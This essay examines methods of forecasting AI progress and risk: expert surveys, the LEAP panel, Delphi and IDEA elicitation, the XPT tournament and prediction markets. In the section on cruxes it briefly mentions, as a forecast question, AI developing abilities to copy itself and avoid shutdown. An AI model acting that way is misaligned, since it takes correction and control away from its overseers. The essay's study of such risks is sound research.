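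Experts' estimates of the chance that machines could do every job by 2080 or by 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. An average in the middle therefore represents hardly anyone's view. It also doesn't show whether the people near 100% knew something that the people near 0% didn't.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

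| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two dates aren't close. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. They point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job may well lead people to give a later date for all occupations.

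The gap between the dates for tasks and for occupations remained when the number of respondents grew eightfold, as one would expect if people shared the same error. Adamczewski merged the two questions and found that the median expert put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also found evidence that people had quoted the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, so a large part of the public has probably seen only the date for tasks, which is earlier.

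One question did draw on each respondent's own specialty. AI Impacts asked people what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. The calculation assumed a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area. If they were right and the acceleration continued, 19 years is too long. The question covered only areas of AI, so it didn't draw on, for example, a virologist's knowledge of virology.

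### Task forecasts that came due

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 survey's shorter-range forecasts for narrow tasks against what AI had publicly achieved by March 2023. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Stretching all the experts' waiting times by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening them by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So the experts had the overall pace about right, though answering 50% every time would have scored only slightly worse, at 0.25.

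Later editions reflect less well on the specialists. In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, respondents gave later dates than in 2016 for the large majority of the tasks carried over from that survey. In October 2023, respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 group for 21 of 32 tasks, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32, and they moved the date for all tasks from 2060 to 2047. Although respondents had published at the leading conferences on the technology behind ChatGPT, their forecasts moved to earlier dates mostly after its release.

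The 2023 respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues charted 35 tasks on a scale from 2025 to 2035 and the other four on a scale from 2050 to 2150. Those four were wiring a house, writing a machine-learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*) that OpenAI's agents had solved one of the seven. Such a proof is also a publishable theorem, so it completed two of the four tasks early. A 50% date allows for early successes, so one would be only weak evidence against the survey. Two related ones in the same field suggest that whatever made the respondents' forecasts too late affected both.

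AI Impacts ran another edition of its survey in 2024. In October 2025, when the answers were at least nine months old, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon".

### A panel that answers again and again

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, fixes several of these problems. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute listed about 4,000 people: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, contributors to leading models, and staff of policy institutions. It also let invitees recommend others. It then gave more weight to groups that made up a smaller share of respondents than of the original lists.

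Each monthly wave covers one theme, and the institute plans to continue for at least three years. On most questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The questions have written resolution criteria, and part of panelists' pay depends on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists also write down their reasons, a record that AI Impacts lacks.

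Because each expert gives a range, the institute can separate the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts from their disagreement with each other. Suppose the mathematician, the security researcher and the virologist expect benchmark scores of 60, 70 and 80 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their uncertainty contributes a variance of 8², or 64. Their forecasts are 10, 0 and 10 points from the mean of 70, so their disagreement contributes the average of 10², 0² and 10², or about 67. The total variance is about 131, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

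The institute found those shares across its own questions, so anyone who copied a typical expert's range would miss about half the variation. For example, when asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability below 30% and another quarter gave one above 81%.

We can't tell from the split whether people disagree because they have different evidence or because they read the same evidence differently, and the best way to combine their answers depends on which it is. Profession explains little of the disagreement. As groups, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Perhaps the questions were too broad for professional knowledge to matter, or perhaps members of each group relied only a little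 on their special knowledge and mostly on the same announcements that everybody reads. Either way, the panel was much less varied than its mix of four professions suggests.

Even with careful wording, survey results can be misreported, as when the institute reported a predicted share of panelists' votes as the probability of rapid AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* gives an example of how far apart the two can be. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to call it rapid if it isn't. They should predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%.

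Because the institute scored answers by squared error, the best prediction was 36%. Under absolute error, it would have been 20%, the likelier of the two outcomes. Few people work this out in the middle of a survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to answering a simpler question than the one asked. The institute defended the design because a vote in 2030 can be scored, unlike a private belief about "rapid" progress. That is a fair reason to include the question, but correcting the wording doesn't reveal what each panelist thought they were answering, so the 23% is hard to use. titotal proposed asking people directly for their probability and then asking a scoreable question about the vote, which would have added one line to the survey.

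### What changed between waves

The institute first repeated a question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

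Averages like these hide many individual changes in both directions. Among the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point, though all had lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some who lowered their forecasts may have had good reasons, but many were probably answering a vague question differently on a different day. Much of that noise cancels out in an average of 264 people, so the small rise is easier to trust than any one person's revision.

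The panel did worse on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so the improvement on their combined result was from three problems to five.

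On METR's measure of software tasks, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model came close to the experts' year-end forecast while the eighth wave was still open, and it had already passed the public's median of 3 hours. The three groups' median forecasts for when AI would reach 8-hour tasks were much further apart: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Forecasters in the same institute's earlier XPT also underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, so LEAP's underestimates in software continue an older pattern.

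Later waves moved from AI's abilities to its effects. The ninth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and harm to democracy. The tenth, from June and July 2026, collected conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

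This format suits a pool of specialists well. A malaria researcher can say what a fast drug-discovery tool would do for patients without guessing whether AI laboratories will build one. Many panelists reasoned this way, and pointed to poverty and weak health systems as obstacles that better drugs wouldn't remove. But LEAP has no separate group of health researchers, so most panelists were answering outside their own field.

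A survey can also lose information when its results are summarized. In February 2026 the institute published a summary of its fifth wave, which included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report differed greatly from the summary, and that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters and has an interest in how people see them. But the complaint is plausible, because most readers will see only the summary.

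### One year of forecasts, scored

The clearest test of a survey of this kind comes from AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers. It collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, as Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe. Most respondents came through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. If any group was going to overestimate AI, it was probably this one. Epoch AI later published the results:

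| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
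| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk rating rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| OpenAI's model autonomy risk rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
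| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but on FrontierMath this was largely because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. With a score of 24%, o3 passed the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, thirteen months ahead, within a few weeks. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, the table would show a large miss in mathematics.

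The benchmark forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents had written and found that some hadn't extended the existing trend, while others thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey also understated the best score to date. It gave 35%, but Dean and Lifland later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a model at 45%, a result that hadn't reached the people who wrote the question.

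On SWE-bench, some respondents argued that programming tasks were especially well suited to the new reasoning models, and the group's forecast came out 7 points too high. Epoch AI doesn't mention this argument among the main reasons people gave on Cybench, although finding and exploiting a flaw in a program is a lot like repairing one, and a computer can check both. The same 421 people made both forecasts, but they seem not to have carried the idea over from software repair to hacking, where their forecast came out 20 points too low. There were few written reasons, so this is only suggestive, but if it's right, the survey should have asked respondents which other fields their argument applied to.

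Forecasts on the three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge the respondents by. The largest error was on biological and related risks, where respondents doubted that a model could give much help to people with little training. Dean and Lifland had expected to leave that question unsettled because OpenAI rewrote its risk categories in April 2025. Epoch AI settled it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition, so the error depends partly on a judgement.

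Revenue came in at almost twice the forecast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error. Most of the error came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a year, which even this very bullish group hadn't expected.

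### Maps of opinion

Defenders of surveys can reply that a survey records what experts believe and shouldn't be scored as a prediction. Grace and colleagues write that the answers "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace adds that governments act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

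For some questions this reply is right. Whatever AI goes on to do, the 2023 responses refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction. Respondents gave a median chance of 5% or 10% to extinction or a similarly bad outcome, depending on the wording. Those who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

Surveys are a much less useful guide to expert opinion on dates. The same population put human-level AI at 2047 or 2116 depending on the question, so many of them probably had no settled date in mind and made one up from whatever the questionnaire had just mentioned. Changes between editions are more trustworthy, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. Even in the slower of its two question formats, the 2023 estimate was 34 years to human-level AI, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. But that change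 came after ChatGPT, and a policymaker who waits for such a change will learn about a jump in progress after everyone else has seen it.

LEAP can't use the reply, since it pays people for accuracy. Unlike a map of opinion, it records who said what and why. The median expert expected a score of 33% on the hard programming test by 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The institute intends to find out which panelists were most accurate on such questions and what they believe about other subjects. Until enough questions resolve, the published median gives their forecasts the same weight as everyone else's.

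## Delphi panels and other structured discussion

The training researcher and the security researcher don't talk to each other in a survey, so neither learns the fact the other knows. Discussion could fix this, but experiments on group decisions suggest that they may well spend the meeting on what they both already know.

### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had 228 students in groups of four choose a student body president from three made-up candidates. Each candidate had 16 facts listed. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so anyone who read everything should have preferred A.

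In some groups, every member read all the material. In the others, each of the four members read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. In half of these groups, the material also made B look best to everyone. In the rest, it favoured B for two members and C for the other two. A group could rebuild the full profiles if its members shared everything they knew. The students had been told beforehand that other members might have information they lacked.

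| What members had read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Parts that favoured B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Parts that favoured B for two members and C for two | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only when members combine what they each know. After discussion, only seven of the 38 groups with split information chose A, the best answer, and all seven included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement between B's supporters and C's supporters to draw out more facts, but groups with that disagreement did no better.

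They give two reasons. The first is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that one person knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four keep quiet, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In a group of twelve, the shared fact has a 99% chance of coming up, while the private one still has 30%. The second reason is that people argue for what they already prefer. After the discussions, students in the split-information groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but hardly any more of his bad points, which they could have learned only from each other.

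Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had won a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they chose. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and a financial reward for choosing well, and the groups still picked the inferior option most of the time. Forecasting panels consist mostly of strangers, and Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that strangers were worse than groups whose members knew each other at naming the culprit in a criminal case when key clues were unshared. Strangers did best when everybody had every clue.

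How far this applies to panels of specialists is uncertain. The psychologists distributed the facts so that each student's share was misleading, and real evidence about AI may not be distributed that way. A virologist also knows that she was invited for her knowledge of viruses, whereas nobody told the students that they had special knowledge. So the experiments show that a group can miss an answer even when its members together have the facts they need, but not how often this happens on expert panels.

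### Delphi and the problem of conformity

In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, published an experiment with Delphi, a format designed to avoid open meetings. Seven experts estimated, from the viewpoint of a Soviet planner, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Over five rounds, the organisers questioned each expert separately about their estimate and reasoning, then passed on the facts and considerations that others had raised, without saying who had raised them. The first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end, the highest was two or three times the lowest.

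Most Delphi panels since then have also shown members a numerical summary, usually the median and the spread. Because members are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public or defend a position to save face. The written reasons matter more than anonymity for sharing information that only one member has. In a meeting, that information can get less attention than facts everybody keeps repeating, but a written summary can give it equal space.

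Nobody found out how many bombs it would have taken, so Dalkey and Helmer could not tell whether the estimates became more accurate as their range narrowed. Estimates can converge because people have learned something, or because they feel uncomfortable far from the median. Suppose the three people who forecast that AI will match experts in 2027, 2029 and 2040 each see the median and move halfway towards it. Their new forecasts are 2028, 2029 and about 2034. The panel now looks far more certain, although the median is still 2029 and nobody has learned anything about AI. The virologist's reason for a late forecast, that cell cultures are slow, also has half as much influence on the mean.

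Two reviews of the experiments on Delphi came to different conclusions. In 1991, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of using judgement. He thought most of the agreement came from pressure to conform, created by the statistical summary shown to the group. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted results and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how well specialists would forecast AI.

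In an earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw the others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but when they did change them, the forecasts tended to become more accurate. If that holds generally, an organiser should worry when a panel converges quickly in response to a median, and should put most of the effort into collecting and circulating reasons.

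### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that goes further by not seeking consensus. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them to clear up ambiguous wording, test the arguments and share evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these estimates mathematically, even if the experts still disagree.

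An expert makes each estimate in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. People tend to be overconfident when asked for, say, a 90% range, and letting them choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce this. Since the levels differ, organisers usually stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before combining them. For example, if a security researcher gives a best guess of 30%, bounds of 20% and 45%, and 60% confidence, organisers can make an 80% range by multiplying each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives bounds of about 17% and 50%.

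Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on AI and malware in a two-hour online workshop. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of creating working malware. The experts then estimated that chance for a group with a language model, given the hardest task the model could solve on the hacking benchmark Cybench. For each of five tasks, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The organisers split the experts into two small groups, because some members' opinions tend to be wasted in groups of more than five, and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups.

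The estimates came to 30–35% for the models of the time. For a model that could solve everything on the test, they came to 40–65%, and the experts disagreed widely. Seven people answered every question. The organisers threw out the answers of two experts who had misread what they were estimating, a mistake that five minutes of discussion had not revealed.

The larger study that followed shows how much work a more thorough version takes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which the organisers had broken into ten factors such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into the network. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates,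 each with a range and a written reason. Superforecasters then led an online workshop on the points of disagreement, and the experts went through the estimates again. The process takes weeks or months, and the organisers used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. Language models played the part of experts in the other eight.

The experts had some difficulty with the task. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI figure the organisers had supplied, and seems to have overlooked that figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

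Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their forecasts were far from the group's average, as they should if everyone has the same information. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may mean that an expert is overconfident, but it could also mean that they know something the others don't.

The questions suit specialists because a security expert only has to estimate how much an AI of a given ability would help an attacker, not when such an AI will arrive. Murray and colleagues set the state of the art at 55% of Cybench tasks, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. Their estimates still apply because they refer to levels of ability rather than dates. Someone else still has to forecast when AI will reach each level, and a cross-field jump would make that forecast wrong.

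### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, asked people to forecast AI progress and then debate it. Its organisers had reason to depart from ordinary forecasting tournaments. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments suit these questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

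The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other risks. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams, and in the fourth each mixed team read another's arguments. Teams wrote up the main reasons for and against each forecast, and prizes went to people whose reasons were persuasive and helped others become more accurate.

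The organisers needed another way to reward forecasts about 2050 or 2100, since nobody could wait for the outcome. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts, and the organisers paid them for how accurate these predictions were. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters did better at this, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so their advantage may come only from knowing each other.

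Frongillo and colleagues would need predictions of this kind to separate shared from private evidence, so the XPT's answers could also help with pooling.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. After the discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

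Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were ideal reasoners who combine evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views and faced little risk that an outcome would soon embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

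Participants who commented on the announcement offered more mundane explanations. One had to wait more than a week for most replies, and by then had forgotten the question. Teams had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and this participant thought three to five people would have worked better, which is also the size IDEA's users prefer. Another had good experiences of changing their mind in conversation but none in slow comment threads, and wanted to set up calls. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These complaints are compatible with Karger and colleagues' explanation, but they mean that XPT tested a rather poor form of discussion, and a better one might have moved people further.

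### What happened to the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles.

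That is a large gain for such a simple step, but the median still didn't beat a formula that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that it beat a formula that assumed no change. Individual forecasters beat neither. The questions favored the formulas, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A set of 38 such questions provides little evidence about sudden jumps.

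Four of the questions concerned fast AI progress. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

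| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though still badly. At least part of their advantage may have come from enthusiasm for their own subject, rather than from knowing something about AI that the superforecasters had missed. On both the AI and the climate questions, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, but it came only in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

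Better pooling could not have fixed the Olympiad forecast. Any average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies between them. If an organiser instead treated the two groups' evidence as completely independent and assumed a starting probability of 1%, the rule for multiplying odds would give about 18%, which still makes gold unlikely. Even that figure is too high, because the evidence was not independent: by the end, the groups had spent months reading each other's arguments. The four questions are not four independent tests either. The three benchmarks all measure language models, and a general improvement in those models raised scores on all three, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed on all of them.

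The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and views about long-term risk were all close to zero.

### Disagreements that discussion doesn't remove

Participants' views may have failed to converge in XPT because they didn't engage with each other enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks on reading, written discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

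The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this 5-point drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

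The main task was to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Suppose a worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these must average to today's forecast (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). The further apart the two figures are, the better the crux, because the person stands to learn more in 2030.

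The best crux that both groups accepted was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were poor cruxes.

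This result is less surprising given how much the groups already agreed about AI progress. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what has happened to other large mammals since humans arrived. The groups differed in these starting points rather than in private facts they could share, which is why exchanging information did so little. A formula that assumes people differ because they have seen different evidence would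 also be wrong for them.

One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because people expect that only surprising new evidence would persuade colleagues whose reasoning they trust. One person can sensibly rely on peers in this way, but if everyone on a panel does, each of them is waiting for somebody else to notice the evidence first.

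## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market pays people to be the first to act on new evidence. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents means traders as a group put the chance at about 20%. A virologist with good reason to think the chance is 40% can pay 20 cents for a share she thinks is worth 40. Her buying raises the price, so anyone who looks at it sees a higher estimate, and nobody has to identify her as an expert or invite her onto a panel first.

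### Paying one person for what she knows

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes a market where one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information. Sensible traders won't bet against her, because her wish to bet suggests that she will win. No trade takes place, so the price never reflects what she knows. This can easily happen with questions about AI in specialised fields, for example when a virologist wants to buy shares and nobody will sell them to her.

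Hanson's remedy is an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. A sponsor who wants the forecast covers the program's losses. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favours a logarithmic formula, partly because it also handles bets that link several questions. Anyone who changes the probability earns:

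profit = b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that happens, so anyone who lowered that outcome's probability loses money. The sponsor chooses b. With a higher b, moving the price takes more money, and moving it in the right direction earns more.

Suppose b is 100 and the virologist moves the price from 20% to 40%. She pays about $29 for about 98 shares, an average of 29 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens, the shares pay $98 and she gains $69. If it doesn't, she loses her $29. If 40% is the right probability, the shares are worth about $39 on average, so she expects to gain about $10. She would expect to gain only about $8 if she stopped at 30% or went on to 50%, so she does best by moving the price to exactly the probability she believes.

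If the security researcher then moves the price from 40% to 70%, he earns or loses money only on his part of the move. The sponsor pays for the whole move from 20% to 70%, however many people contributed to it. With a starting price of 20%, the sponsor can lose at most $161, and if 20% was a fair estimate, the expected loss is at most $50.

Few virologists would take part for ten dollars. The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the subsidy parameter, b, as what the sponsor pays for information, and argues that it should depend on how important the question is. To make the virologist's knowledge worth $1,000 to her, the sponsor would need to set b at about 9,600 and could lose about $15,400. Everyone else could then read the price for free, which may be why there are few sponsors.

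A market can also combine independent evidence that an average of forecasts would not. In the example of the two specialists, each forecasts a 10% chance of a jump with a base rate of 2%, and their evidence is independent. Averaging their forecasts gives 10%, but their combined evidence implies 38%. In a market, the first specialist moves the price from 2% to 10%. If the second only compares the price with his own forecast, he has no reason to trade, and the price stays at 10%. If he asks why the price rose, he can conclude that somebody else has found evidence too, add his own, and buy until the price reaches 38%. But the price doesn't show whether the earlier buyer had separate evidence or the same evidence as him.

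### What laboratory traders could work out

Outside a laboratory it is hard to tell whether traders reason in this way, because nobody knows what information each of them had. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, solved this problem by controlling what each trader knew. Volunteers traded an asset whose value depended on which of three states had occurred. The experimenters told half the traders one of the two states that had not occurred, and told the other half the other. Together the traders had enough information to identify the state, but no individual did.

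Suppose an asset could be worth 50, 240 or 490, each equally likely, and its true value is 50. Traders who know that it isn't 240 expect 270 on average, and traders who know that it isn't 490 expect 145. Anyone who knew that it wasn't 50 would expect 365 and would pay 300. Since nobody offers 300, an alert trader can work out that nobody knows this, so the value must be 50. If traders don't think about the missing offers, the price should be near 270.

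Plott and Sunder tried three designs. Prices reflected the combined clues in two of them, one where traders could buy a separate share for each state and one where a single asset paid every holder the same amount. In the third, a single asset paid different people different amounts, and the clues didn't combine. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the two successful designs with 144 students and four times as much data. This time, prices were typically closer to what one would expect if traders ignored each other's bids than to the true value.

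Corgnet and colleagues then tested markets with both features, a separate share for each state and the same payout for every holder. In all eight sessions, prices came closer to the true value than to the price expected if traders ignored each other. Markets such as Polymarket have both features, so the result is encouraging for them, though Corgnet and colleagues want others to replicate it first. The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, calls the combining of information in markets "fragile".

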